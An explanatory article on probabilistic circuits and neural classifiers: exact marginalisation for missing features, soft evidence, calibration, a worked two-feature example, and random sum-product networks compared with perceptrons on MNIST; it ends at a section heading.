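# Probabilistic circuits and neural classifiers under missing and noisy inputs

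## What a probabilistic circuit is and what calibration means

A probabilistic circuit is a graph of additions and multiplications that represents a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values a set of variables can take. If the graph obeys a few structural rules, a single pass through it can compute exact probabilities that most other probabilistic models can only approximate, such as the probability of a diagnosis when half of the patient's test results are missing. This makes circuits look attractive for missing and noisy inputs, because standard neural classifiers don't model how their inputs are distributed.

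A neural classifier takes a complete input x, such as the pixels of a picture or a row of test results, and returns a probability for each possible class y. Training fits p(y | x), the probability of the class given the input, and nothing more. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, notes that p(y | x) offers no meaningful way to predict one part of the input from the rest. This matters as soon as a value is missing. Let o stand for the observed part of an input and m for the missing part. The class probability given o alone is

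p(y | o) = ∫ p(y | o, m) p(m | o) dm

with a sum in place of the integral when the variables are discrete. The classifier supplies the first factor under the integral. The second factor is the distribution of the missing values given the observed ones, and the classifier contains no estimate of it. A standard network also needs a number at every input node, so its users fill the gap with a zero, an average or some better guess. They can also train the network on examples with gaps, which helps with the kinds of gap that the training covered.

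A probabilistic circuit stores p(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and class, treating the class as one more variable. Both factors in the formula follow from it. Modeling the joint distribution is a much larger task, though, and circuits have been less accurate on complete inputs as a result. París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez (2020) report in *Sum-product networks* that an early circuit reached 84% accuracy in 2012 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which was among the best scores at the time. By the time of their survey, neural networks had reached 99.3%.

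### Three kinds of node

Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Circuits* (2020), give a recursive definition. Write C(x) for the value that a circuit C returns for an assignment x to all its variables, the class included. Then C takes one of three forms:

- an input node, C(x) = f(x), where f is a simple distribution, usually over a single variable (a Gaussian for a temperature, a table of two probabilities for a yes-or-no symptom);
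- a product node, C(x) = C₁(x) × C₂(x) × …;
- a sum node, C(x) = w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x) + …, with weights that are never negative and that add up to 1.

Each Cᵢ is itself a circuit, and branches may share parts. Evaluation runs from the input nodes up to the top node, called the root, whose value is the probability of x (or its density, for continuous variables).

A product node treats its children as independent. A sum node is a mixture in which the data come from the first child with probability w₁, from the second with probability w₂, and so on. Mixing lets the circuit represent dependence even though each product assumes independence. For example, suppose a sum node has two products as children, one for people with flu and one for people without. Fever and cough are independent within each product but dependent in the sum, because a fever makes the flu branch more probable, and a cough is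 more probable in that branch.

### Why an integral can pass through the graph

Summing out 30 missing yes-or-no variables by brute force means adding 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, and there is no general way to avoid this in an arbitrary graph of sums and products. Two restrictions on the graph solve the problem. Both concern a node's scope, the set of variables it depends on.

A circuit is smooth if all children of each sum node have the same scope. It is decomposable if no two children of any product node share a variable.

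Suppose that we want to integrate out some variables z and keep the others, u. At a sum node the integral of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the integrals:

∫ [w₁C₁(u, z) + w₂C₂(u, z)] dz = w₁ ∫ C₁(u, z) dz + w₂ ∫ C₂(u, z) dz

At a decomposable product node each missing variable occurs in one child only. The other children are constants as far as that variable is concerned, so its integral moves inside the one child that contains it:

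∫∫ A(z₁) B(z₂) dz₁ dz₂ = ∫ A(z₁) dz₁ × ∫ B(z₂) dz₂

Repeating the two steps moves every integral down to an input node, where the integral of a distribution over a single variable is 1. The whole procedure therefore consists of setting the input nodes of the missing variables to 1 and evaluating the circuit once, as usual. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of edges in the graph, however many variables are missing.

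A product node is not decomposable if its children share a variable, and summing over that variable in each child separately can then give the wrong result. For example, let f be the distribution of a fair coin, with f(0) = f(1) = ½, and let a product node multiply f(x) by f(x). The correct sum over x is ¼ + ¼ = ½, but summing each factor separately gives 1 × 1 = 1, which is twice the correct value.

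The sum node w₁f(x₁) + w₂g(x₂) over two yes-or-no variables is not smooth, because one child contains only x₁ and the other only x₂. Summing out x₂ correctly gives 2w₁f(x₁) + w₂, since the first term occurs once for each value of x₂. Setting the input node for x₂ to 1 gives w₁f(x₁) + w₂, which is too small. Multiplying the first child by a node over x₂ that returns 1 for both values supplies the missing factor of 2. Choi and colleagues show that the same repair works for any decomposable circuit over discrete variables and makes the graph grow at most quadratically. With a continuous variable that ranges over the whole real line, the constant node has an infinite integral, and in that case the original graph never described a proper distribution. Peharz accordingly calls smoothness somewhat cosmetic, while decomposability is the more demanding condition.

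Choi and colleagues prove that a graph must be smooth and decomposable if this procedure is to give correct marginals for every choice of weights and input distributions. A circuit that lacks either property may still allow another fast method for a particular marginal, but its structure alone doesn't guarantee one.

### Queries and the properties they need

A type of query is tractable on a class of circuits if an algorithm can answer it exactly in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. The same class can be tractable for one type of query but not for another.

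Marginal queries, which ask for the probability of some values with everything else summed out, need smoothness and decomposability, as above. Conditional queries need nothing further, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two marginals, p(y | o) = p(y, o) / p(o). The conditional distribution can also be written as its own circuit, in which each sum node keeps its children but changes their weights. The new weight of child i is proportional to wᵢCᵢ(o), its old weight times the probability it gives to the observed values, so weight shifts toward the children that fit the observations better.

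Finding the most probable completion, the single most likely joint setting of all the unobserved variables, is harder. As with integrals, the maximum of a decomposable product is the product of its factors' maxima, but the maximum of a weighted sum is generally not the weighted sum of the maxima. Choi and colleagues mix two Gaussians with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted average of their separate peaks is 0.212, while the peak of the mixture is 0.161. This problem disappears if the circuit is deterministic, meaning that for any complete input, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero. A sum with only one non-zero term equals its largest term, so the algorithm can replace every sum by a maximum and work upwards as before. However, determinism is a heavy restriction. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that for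 some distributions with a compact decomposable circuit, any deterministic one that approximates the distribution closely must be exponentially large.

Classification with missing features does not need determinism. Only the class has to be predicted, and there are usually few classes, so one can compute the marginal p(y, o) for each class y and pick the class with the largest value.

Multiplying two circuits, for example to merge two models of the same variables, brings in a further condition. Consider one product node from each circuit. If both split their variables into the same two groups, u and v, then

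A(u)B(v) × A′(u)B′(v) = [A(u)A′(u)] × [B(v)B′(v)]

and the result is again a decomposable product, with two smaller multiplications left to do. If the second node splits the variables differently, the factors do not pair up. A structured-decomposable circuit avoids this by splitting the variables at all its product nodes according to one fixed tree, and two circuits that follow the same tree can be multiplied in polynomial time. Vergari, Choi and colleagues, in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, work out such conditions for a whole family of operations, including quotients, powers and logarithms. A shared tree is the standard condition and not quite a necessary one: *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) gives a method for multiplying some circuits with different trees, provided that the trees meet a weaker matching condition.

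| Query | What the circuit computes | Properties needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a complete input | One evaluation | None, if the circuit is already normalised |
| Marginal | Integral or sum over the missing variables | Smooth, decomposable |
| Conditional | Ratio of two marginals | Smooth, decomposable |
| Means and covariances | Integrals of values weighted by probability | Smooth, decomposable |
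| Most probable completion | Maximum over all unobserved variables | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic |
| Product of two circuits | A new circuit for the product | Smooth, decomposable, with a shared variable tree |

### Where the models came from, and how training sets the weights

The ideas behind probabilistic circuits predate the name. In 2003 Adnan Darwiche compiled Bayesian networks, a kind of graphical probability model, into arithmetic circuits. Arthur Choi and Darwiche (2017), in *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits*, describe how that work already relied on decomposability and smoothness. Poon and Domingos modified the design in 2011, mainly by learning the model directly from data instead of starting from a Bayesian network, and called the result a sum-product network. Among later researchers, París and colleagues write "complete" for smooth and "selective" for deterministic.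 Peharz describes arithmetic circuits as essentially the smooth, decomposable and deterministic case, and sum-product networks as the smooth and decomposable one. Several related models with their own names followed before Choi and colleagues proposed "probabilistic circuits" as the common term in an October 2020 manuscript. The term is still used, although they have left the manuscript unpublished and unfinished.

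Training a circuit means choosing the graph, the weights and the parameters of the input nodes. Some methods learn the graph by alternately clustering the training examples to make a sum node and splitting the variables into groups that look independent to make a product node. Others fix the graph in advance. There are two main objectives for training the weights, and the difference between them matters for nearly every experiment on missing inputs.

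Generative training maximises the log-likelihood of the joint data, the sum of log p(x, y) over the training examples. Discriminative training minimises the cross-entropy, the sum of −log p(y | x), which is also the objective used to train neural classifiers. A circuit computes p(y | x) as the ratio p(x, y) / p(x), with both terms coming from the same graph. Gradient descent works for either objective. Generative training can also use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating how much each branch contributes to the probability of each example and recomputing the weights from those estimates. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best weights.

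The two objectives are related by log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x). For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, log p(x) covers 784 pixels, while log p(y | x) covers one label. Generative training can therefore raise its score a good deal by modelling the pixels better, while the class probabilities hardly improve or even get worse. ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly notes that a good fit to the joint distribution does not guarantee that the conditional probabilities derived from it are trustworthy.

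Discriminative training has the opposite weakness. Multiplying p(x, y) by any positive function of x alone leaves p(y | x) unchanged, so training with cross-entropy on complete inputs does not require the circuit to match the real distribution of the inputs. The circuit still sums out missing features exactly, but the distribution it uses for them may differ greatly from the data. For this reason, some circuits are trained on a mix of the generative and discriminative objectives.

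### Calibration

A circuit's answer is exact if it matches what the circuit's model implies. If a circuit returns 0.9 for a class, its stored distribution gives that class a probability of 0.9, up to rounding. Whether the class is correct nine times in ten depends on how well the model fits reality. Peharz uses the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" for cases where the model strays too far from reality.

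Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose that a model makes 100 predictions, each with 90% confidence, and that 70 of them are right. The model is overconfident, with a gap of 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages such gaps. One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of all predictions:

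ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

If the 100 predictions above are the whole test set, the ECE is 0.20. If the model also makes 100 predictions with 60% confidence, and 60 of them are right, the second group has no gap and the ECE falls to ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

A low ECE can be misleading. A model that ignores its input and always predicts the most common class, with that class's overall frequency as its confidence, has an ECE near zero but is useless as a classifier, so ECE means little without accuracy. Errors can also cancel within a group. If a model is 90% confident in its predictions for 50 cats and 50 dogs, and gets all of the cats and 40 of the dogs right, the group shows no gap between confidence and accuracy, although the model is underconfident on cats and overconfident on dogs. Finally, ECE depends on the test set, and a model that is well calibrated on clean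 photographs can be poorly calibrated on blurred ones. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy and calibration when inputs no longer resemble the training data.

### Four things that can be wrong with an input

"Missing and noisy inputs" covers four situations, and a circuit's exact arithmetic helps with them to very different degrees.

**When the user knows which values are missing**, the circuit sums them out. ICLR Blogposts contrast this with imputation, which fills each gap with a single guess and discards the uncertainty about it. Summing out is appropriate only if the values are missing at random, meaning that whether a value is missing can depend on the observed values but not on the missing value itself. A lab that accidentally loses one sample in fifty meets this condition. A sensor that cuts out whenever the temperature passes 80 degrees violates it, because a missing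 reading is then evidence of heat, which a circuit ignores if it only sums over all temperatures. The circuit can use this evidence if it also models the cut-outs, with an extra variable that records whether a reading arrived.

**Readings known to be unreliable.** Suppose that a smoke detector goes off in 90% of cases with smoke and 20% of cases without. When it goes off, the user can enter the pair (0.9, 0.2) instead of a definite "smoke". This is called soft evidence. It gives the likelihood of the alarm under each possible true value, so the two numbers need not add up to 1. The circuit multiplies them into the input nodes for smoke and sums that variable out, and the rest of the computation is unchanged. A certain reading of smoke is the special case (1, 0), and a missing reading is (1, 1). The method requires a correct error rate for the sensor, and errors that are independent between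 sensors once the true values are fixed, but the circuit provides neither.

**Undetected corruption.** An input can be wrong without being flagged, as when someone types a blood pressure of 180 instead of 130 or a faulty camera flips some pixels. The circuit then treats the wrong value as certain and computes an exact answer from the wrong input. Unlike a plain classifier, it can also compute how probable each entry is given all the others, which can reveal a value that fits badly but not a wrong value that looks plausible.

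**Out-of-distribution inputs** come from a source unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a model of handwritten digits. Every value may be accurate and complete, but no class is correct. Exact conditioning doesn't prevent a confident answer, because p(y | x) is divided by p(x) and so always adds up to 1 over the classes. If the joint probability of the shoe is 10⁻²⁰⁰ with the digit 3, 10⁻²⁰³ with the digit 8, and far smaller with the rest, the circuit returns a 3 with 99.9% confidence. A low input likelihood p(x) may indicate that the input is unfamiliar. The circuit computes p(x) along the way, but the division removes it from the final answer, so a user has to look at it separately. Only experiments can show whether p(x) is reliably lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

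## A two-feature circuit worked by hand

The circuit in this section has a class Y, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂. Its lower part consists of two product nodes, A and B. Under A each feature has a probability of 0.9 of being 1, and under B each has a probability of 0.1. Two sum nodes mix these components, one sum for each class:

p(x₁, x₂ | Y = 1) = 0.8 A(x₁, x₂) + 0.2 B(x₁, x₂)

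p(x₁, x₂ | Y = 0) = 0.3 A(x₁, x₂) + 0.7 B(x₁, x₂)

The root gives each class its prior weight of 0.5. The circuit is smooth and decomposable, but it isn't deterministic, because A and B are both non-zero for every input.

Suppose that both features are 1. The pass starts at the bottom:

- A = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and B = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- class 1: 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65
- class 0: 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25

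The probability of class 1 is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.25) = 0.722. The two priors are equal and cancel, so the calculations below leave them out.

If X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 0, A is 0.9 × 0.1 and B is 0.1 × 0.9. Both equal 0.09, so each class also gets 0.09 whatever the mixing weights are, and the probability of class 1 is 0.5.

### One feature missing

Now let X₁ be 1 and X₂ be missing. The input nodes for X₂ return 1 in both components, because 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. This leaves A = 0.9 and B = 0.1. Class 1 gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and class 0 gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The probability of class 1 is 0.74 / 1.08 = 0.685.

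This should equal the average of the two complete answers, 0.722 and 0.5, weighted by how probable each value of X₂ is. The earlier passes already contain the weights. The class values add up to 0.90 when X₂ is 1 and to 0.18 when it is 0, so given X₁ = 1, X₂ is 1 with probability 0.90 / 1.08 = 5/6. The average is

5/6 × 0.722 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.685

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, derive this identity for any joint distribution and any set of missing features.

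Conditioning the circuit on X₁ = 1 is another way to get the same weights. Under class 1, the weights of A and B change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973 and 0.027. Under class 0, they change from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.794 and 0.206. The weights of class 1 and class 0 become 0.685 and 0.315. Evaluating the conditioned circuit at X₂ = 1 returns 5/6.

Filling in the missing X₂ with its most common value, 1, gives 0.722, the same confidence as if X₂ had been observed to be 1. Averaging over both values, weighted by their overall frequencies of 0.54 and 0.46, gives 0.62. This is too low, because X₂ is much more likely than usual to be 1 when X₁ = 1. In *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees*, Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues (2020) make the same objection to filling in means, medians or most common values, which amounts to assuming that the features are independent.

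In this circuit all three numbers favour class 1, so a bad fill lowers confidence but not accuracy. *Tensorial Mixture Models* (Sharir, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where it lowers accuracy too. Six combinations of two features and a class are almost equally probable. Class 0 occurs with all four settings of the features, and class 1 only with the two in which X₂ is 1. The probabilities differ just enough to make class 1 slightly more probable than class 0 whenever X₂ is 1. X₂ is always missing, and 1 is its more common value, so filling in the likeliest value always leads to class 1. That is right a third of the time, while summing X₂ out leads to class 0, which is right two thirds of the time.

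These comparisons apply to a classifier trained on complete data and then used on inputs with missing values. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) shows that filling in the mean can work perfectly well in the limit of large data if gaps in the training data are filled the same way. In the two-feature case, the mean of X₂ is 0.54, which never occurs as a real reading, so a flexible enough network can learn to treat 0.54 as a code for "missing" and return 0.685.

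### An unreliable reading

The notation in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2013) covers all of these cases. Each possible value of a variable has an indicator, which is 1 if the value is consistent with the evidence and 0 otherwise. With λ₁ and λ₀ as the indicators for X₂, its input node returns 0.9λ₁ + 0.1λ₀ in component A and 0.1λ₁ + 0.9λ₀ in component B.

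Soft evidence changes the values that the X₂ input nodes return in A and B. Suppose a sensor measures X₂ and errs 20% of the time, whichever value is true. A reading of 1 then has a likelihood of 0.8 if X₂ is really 1 and 0.2 if it is really 0. The input node returns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 in A and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 in B, and the rest of the pass goes as before. X₁ is 1 in every row of the table.

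| Evidence on X₂ | (λ₁, λ₀) | A | B | Class 1 | Class 0 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1 | (1, 0) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.722 |
| Certainly 0 | (0, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Missing | (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.685 |
| Sensor reads 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.666 | 0.026 | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.712 |
| Sensor reads 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.234 | 0.074 | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.623 |

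In the last row, class 1 still has a probability of 0.623 even though the sensor reads 0. Given X₁ = 1, X₂ was five times as likely to be 1 as 0 before the reading. A reading of 0 is only four times as likely when X₂ = 0 as when X₂ = 1, so the odds after the reading are five to four that X₂ is 1 and the sensor is wrong.

A user who treats a false reading of 0 as certain gets a probability of 0.5 for class 1. If the sensor errs 20% of the time, 62.3% of the cases with X₁ = 1 and a reading of 0 belong to class 1, so the answer is off by about 12 percentage points. Treating a reading of 1 as certain causes a much smaller error, giving 0.722 instead of 0.712, because that reading is consistent with X₁ = 1.

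Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, as *New Advances and Theoretical Insights into EDML* (2012) points out, so (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 4) give the same class probabilities. Terms vary between authors, which can lead to mistakes. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) calls a set of likelihoods "virtual evidence" and keeps "soft evidence" for a report that states a new probability for the variable. Suppose an expert who has already taken X₁ into account concludes that X₂ is 1 with probability 0.2. The right answer is then 0.2 × 0.722 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.544. Entering (0.2, 0.8) as likelihoods would count X₁ a second time and return 0.623.

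The sensor's error rate must be supplied by the user or learned from data. If a user enters 5% when the true rate is 20%, a reading of 0 gives 0.546 instead of 0.623. The rate can be estimated from examples that record both the reading and the true value. The circuit can instead be trained on the noisy readings themselves, so that X₂ stands for the reading. It then needs no separate error rate, but its probabilities will become miscalibrated if the sensor's error rate changes.

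Even without an error rate, one can check how well a suspicious value fits the others. Darwiche shows that the derivatives of the circuit with respect to the indicators give this for every variable, and that one further pass computes them all. For X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, with the priors included, the derivatives are 0.45 for X₂ = 1 and 0.09 for X₂ = 0, so the probability of a 0 given X₁ = 1 was 0.09 / 0.54, or one in six. This is weak grounds for rejecting the 0, because a false 0 is hard to tell from a correct one with only one other feature to compare against.

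### From a correct joint distribution to calibrated answers

All the numbers so far follow from the distribution stored in the circuit. They should also match observed frequencies if the stored distribution is the true one and values are missing at random.

Write o for the observed values and m for the pattern of gaps, meaning which features are missing. Because the arithmetic is exact, the first premise makes the circuit's answer equal to the true p(y | o). The cases that a user actually meets also share a pattern of gaps, however, and the frequency of class y among them is

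p(y | o, m) = p(y | o) × p(m | o, y) / p(m | o)

The last two factors cancel if, given the observed values, the pattern is equally probable under every class. Sharir and colleagues prove that the factors cancel if the pattern doesn't depend on the missing values and depends on the class only through the features. They use this to show that summing out the missing values leads to the best possible choice of class for any process that produces gaps and meets these conditions. The cancellation also makes the class probabilities correct.

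Correct conditional probabilities imply calibration. The cases for which the circuit returns 0.685 may differ in their observed values and in which values are missing. But among cases that share the same observed and missing features, with the same observed values, the frequency of class 1 is 0.685, so it is also 0.685 across all the cases that receive this output. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) states the general result that every ideal forecast is auto-calibrated. A forecast is ideal if it gives every outcome its true probability given what the forecaster knows, and auto-calibrated if, among the cases that receive a given forecast, the outcomes follow that forecast. The same argument applies within each pattern of missing values, so under the two premises the circuit is calibrated for complete inputs, for inputs without X₂, and for every other pattern. For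 soft evidence, the error rates must also be correct.

A good calibration score doesn't prove that a model has the joint distribution right. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) notes that a forecaster can overlook relevant information and still be calibrated. For example, a model that ignores X₂ and returns 0.685 when X₁ is 1 and 0.283 when X₁ is 0 is calibrated on data from this circuit.

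### When a gap carries information

Suppose that X₂ is missing half the time when it is 0 and a tenth of the time when it is 1. Given X₁ = 1, X₂ is five times as likely to be 1 as 0, but it is also five times as likely to be missing when it is 0. These ratios cancel, so when X₂ is missing it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the true frequency of class 1 is the midpoint of 0.722 and 0.5, which is 0.611. The circuit returns 0.685 because it sums over X₂ without accounting for how the chance of being missing depends on X₂'s value.

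The fix is to treat a missing value as a reading from an unreliable sensor. X₂ goes missing with probability 0.1 if it is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0, and entering (0.1, 0.5) gives 0.611. A larger model can do the same with extra variables that record which values were observed. *Hard and Soft EM in Bayesian Network Learning from Incomplete Data* (2020) notes that when values are not missing at random, a model must account explicitly for the gaps to learn correctly and give valid answers. As with the sensor, the rates have to come from another source, because data with X₂ missing don't show how often the missing values were 0.

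Whether a value is missing can also depend directly on the class. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of predicting a brain injury from a patient's medication. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say what they take, so a blank in that field is evidence of injury. In records of 678 trauma patients at a Bordeaux hospital, they found no entry for low blood oxygen in 32.7% of the severe cases and 13.7% of the others. Of the 121 patients without an entry, 48 (40%) had severe injuries, compared with 22% of all patients. Staff might well skip the measurement for people who look fine, which would make a blank evidence against severe injury, so the direction of the effect is hard to guess in advance.

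In the two-feature example, suppose X₂ is missing at the hospital's rates of 32.7% in class 1 and 13.7% in class 0. When X₁ is 1 and X₂ is missing, the true frequency of class 1 is 0.84, but the circuit gives 0.685. The circuit is also wrong on complete inputs. When both features are observed and equal to 1, it gives 0.722, but the true frequency is 0.67 because observing X₂ at all is now evidence for class 0. A missing X₂ is therefore stronger evidence for class 1 than an observed 1.

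This case is easy to overlook because gaps that depend on the class can count as missing at random during training, when the class is usually observed, but not at prediction time, when it is unknown. With such gaps in the training data, maximum likelihood can still recover the joint distribution. Catoire and colleagues distinguish p(y | o) from p(y | o, m) and show that the two can differ even when the training data are missing at random.

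On the hospital data, they compared two methods. The first fits a separate logistic regression for each pattern of gaps and targets p(y | o, m). The second, multiple imputation, fills each gap several times with plausible values and targets p(y | o). The separate regressions had a Brier score of 0.165, against 0.228 for imputation. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. I would not put much weight on this result.

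Predicting the overall rate of 21.7% for every patient would score about 0.170. The imputation model did worse than this baseline, and the separate models did only slightly better.

Using the pattern of gaps is also risky because the pattern can change. If the hospital starts measuring blood oxygen in everyone, a blank no longer means what it did in the training data, and a model that relies on blanks will be wrong. Catoire and colleagues call this missingness shift. A correct p(y | o) doesn't depend on how the hospital used to choose what to measure, which is a reason to prefer plain summing out when those choices are likely to change.

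### When the stored distribution is wrong

The other premise fails, to some degree, for every model that learns from data. A simple case shows how badly. Take a single feature that is 1 with probability 0.8 in class 1 and 0.2 in class 0, with equal priors. When it is 1, class 1 has a probability of 0.8. Now suppose that the data contain this feature three times, perhaps because three columns of a table derive from one measurement, and that the circuit multiplies the three as though they were independent given the class. When all three are 1 it returns

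0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 0.985

The true rate is still 0.8, since the copies add no information. The circuit is smooth and decomposable, and its arithmetic is exact. It still picks the right class 80% of the time, but its expected calibration error is now about 0.185.

Naive Bayes treats all features as independent given the class, and its users have long known about this problem. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) describes how a redundant copy of a feature gains influence at the expense of the other features. *Locally Weighted Naive Bayes* (2012) notes that the method often classifies surprisingly well, even though its probability estimates suffer when independence fails. More data won't help, because no setting of the parameters can represent the dependence.

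A sum node can represent the dependence between the three copies. Suppose component A sets all three copies to 1 and component B sets all three to 0. Class 1 mixes the components with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and class 0 mixes them with weights 0.2 and 0.8. This circuit has the same shape as the one at the start of the section, and it returns 0.8. The earlier mistake came from the choice of graph, and other probabilistic circuits can avoid it. But a learning algorithm has to find the dependences, and a circuit for hundreds of pixels will miss some.

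Missing values reduce this error. If one of the three copies is missing, the faulty circuit sums it out and returns 0.941. If two are missing, it returns 0.8, which is correct. The same happens if the two-feature circuit is replaced by a naive Bayes model with the right probabilities for each feature separately. With X₂ missing, this model returns the correct 0.685, but with both features equal to 1, it returns 0.826 instead of 0.722. So when confidence falls as inputs go missing, which later experiments with missing pixels also measure, part of the drop may occur because the model was overconfident when it had all its inputs.

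Conversely, a circuit trained only to predict the class from complete inputs might return the correct class probabilities, 0.722 and 0.5, but store 1/6 instead of 5/6 as the probability that X₂ = 1 given X₁ = 1. Tests on complete inputs would not reveal this error, but with X₁ = 1 and X₂ missing, the circuit would return 0.537 instead of 0.685.

For the same reason, a recalibration fitted to complete inputs may not work on incomplete ones. Taking the cube root of the odds corrects the faulty circuit's 0.985 to 0.8 when all three copies are present, but when two are missing it turns a correct 0.8 into 0.61.

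## Digits with missing pixels: random sum-product networks against multilayer perceptrons

Summing out missing values gives good answers only if training has produced a good joint distribution. In *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018) tested this by deleting pixels from images of handwritten digits and measuring how far classifiers' accuracy fell. They compared circuits with multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. They also trained the same circuit in several ways, which lets us separate the effect of its structure from that of its training.

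### Building a circuit at random

Most earlier methods learned the circuit's graph from data, which was slow and hard to scale. Peharz and colleagues generate the graph at random and rely on its size. They start with the set of all pixels, split it at random into two halves, split each half again, and stop after a chosen number of levels. They then repeat the procedure from the full set with new random splits, typically 20 or 40 times. They call each set of pixels a region and the whole hierarchy a region graph.

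The next step is to add nodes to each region. The smallest regions get several input distributions each, the intermediate ones get several sum nodes each, and the full set gets one sum node per class. Wherever a region splits in two, the circuit multiplies every node of one half by every node of the other, and each sum node of the parent region computes a weighted sum of all the products.

With four pixels, one level of splitting and two input distributions per half, a first split into {1, 3} and {2, 4} gives 2 × 2 = 4 products. A second repeat might split the pixels into {1, 4} and {2, 3}, which gives four more, so the root for each class mixes eight products. The circuit is smooth because all eight products cover the same four pixels, and it is decomposable because the two halves of a split never overlap. Any circuit built this way has both properties.

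MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels each, so three levels of splitting leave regions of 98 pixels. Each input distribution is a product of 98 Gaussians, one per pixel, with learned means. Peharz and colleagues fix every variance at 1 because learning the variances gave worse results. With 40 repeats and 20 nodes per region, the circuit has about 2.1 million mixing weights and 0.6 million means.

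In the model's full name, random tensorised sum-product network, "tensorised" means that one array holds all the nodes of a region. A product layer can then take the outer product of two arrays, and a sum layer can multiply by a matrix of weights. Graphics processors do both quickly, but the circuits still ran about ten times slower than perceptrons of similar size, which Peharz and colleagues attribute to their simple implementation.

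The root for class k returns p(x | class k). All the roots share the nodes below them, much as the two classes shared components A and B in the two-feature circuit.

Random circuits split the variables without regard to which ones belong together, and on some data they fit worse as a result. In a follow-up, *Random Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Vergari and colleagues (2019) fitted random circuits to 20 standard binary datasets. On 12 of them, the random circuits had a higher test log-likelihood than LearnSPN, a well-known method that learns the graph. But on a dataset of DNA sequences their average log-likelihood per example was −97.2, against −82.5 for LearnSPN, and on a dataset of web advertisements it was −48.5, against −19.7.

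### Mixing two objectives

The 2018 experiments train the circuits by minimising

λ × CE + (1 − λ) × nLL

CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y | x), and nLL is the average of −log p(x | y) divided by the number of input variables. Training is purely discriminative when λ is 1 and purely generative when λ is 0.

Dividing by the number of pixels changes how λ should be interpreted. A digit has 784 pixels, so at λ = 0.2 the weight on log p(x | y) is 0.8 / 784, or about 0.001, while the weight on log p(y | x) is 0.2. One unit of improvement in the class term therefore counts as much as 196 units in the pixel term. Training at λ = 0.2 still strongly favors getting the class right, even though the generative term has the larger weight before the division.

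Peharz and colleagues also adapt dropout, a common training method that hides a random share of a network's inputs or units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. When dropout hides a pixel, the circuit sums it out. At the sum nodes, dropout sets a random subset of the products to zero. Large circuits fitted the MNIST training set as completely as perceptrons did, but without dropout they stayed below 97% accuracy on the test set.

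### Complete inputs

On complete inputs the circuits came close to the perceptrons.

| Dataset | Circuit accuracy | Perceptron accuracy | Circuit cross-entropy | Perceptron cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.19% | 98.32% | 0.0852 | 0.0874 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.52% | 90.81% | 0.3525 | 0.2965 |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts by topic) | 47.80% | 49.05% | 1.6954 | 1.6180 |

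The gap on MNIST is 13 of 10,000 test digits, which could be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST it is 129 of 10,000 pictures, too many to explain by chance. The newsgroups test set has only 3,770 posts, so its gap of 1.25 points is weak evidence for or against a real difference.

The table gives the best test value for each measure, and these values come from models of different sizes. The circuit with the best MNIST accuracy had 8.5 million parameters, against 2.64 million for the perceptron, and the circuit with the best cross-entropy had 17 million. The perceptrons also benefited from batch normalisation and carefully chosen starting weights, methods with no counterpart yet for circuits. Without them, the perceptrons scored 98.09%, 89.81% and 48.81%.

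Neither kind of model used information about which pixels were neighbours, so both would have done just as well if the pixels had been shuffled the same way in every picture. The result therefore doesn't apply to convolutional networks, which use this information and do better on images.

### Deleting pixels

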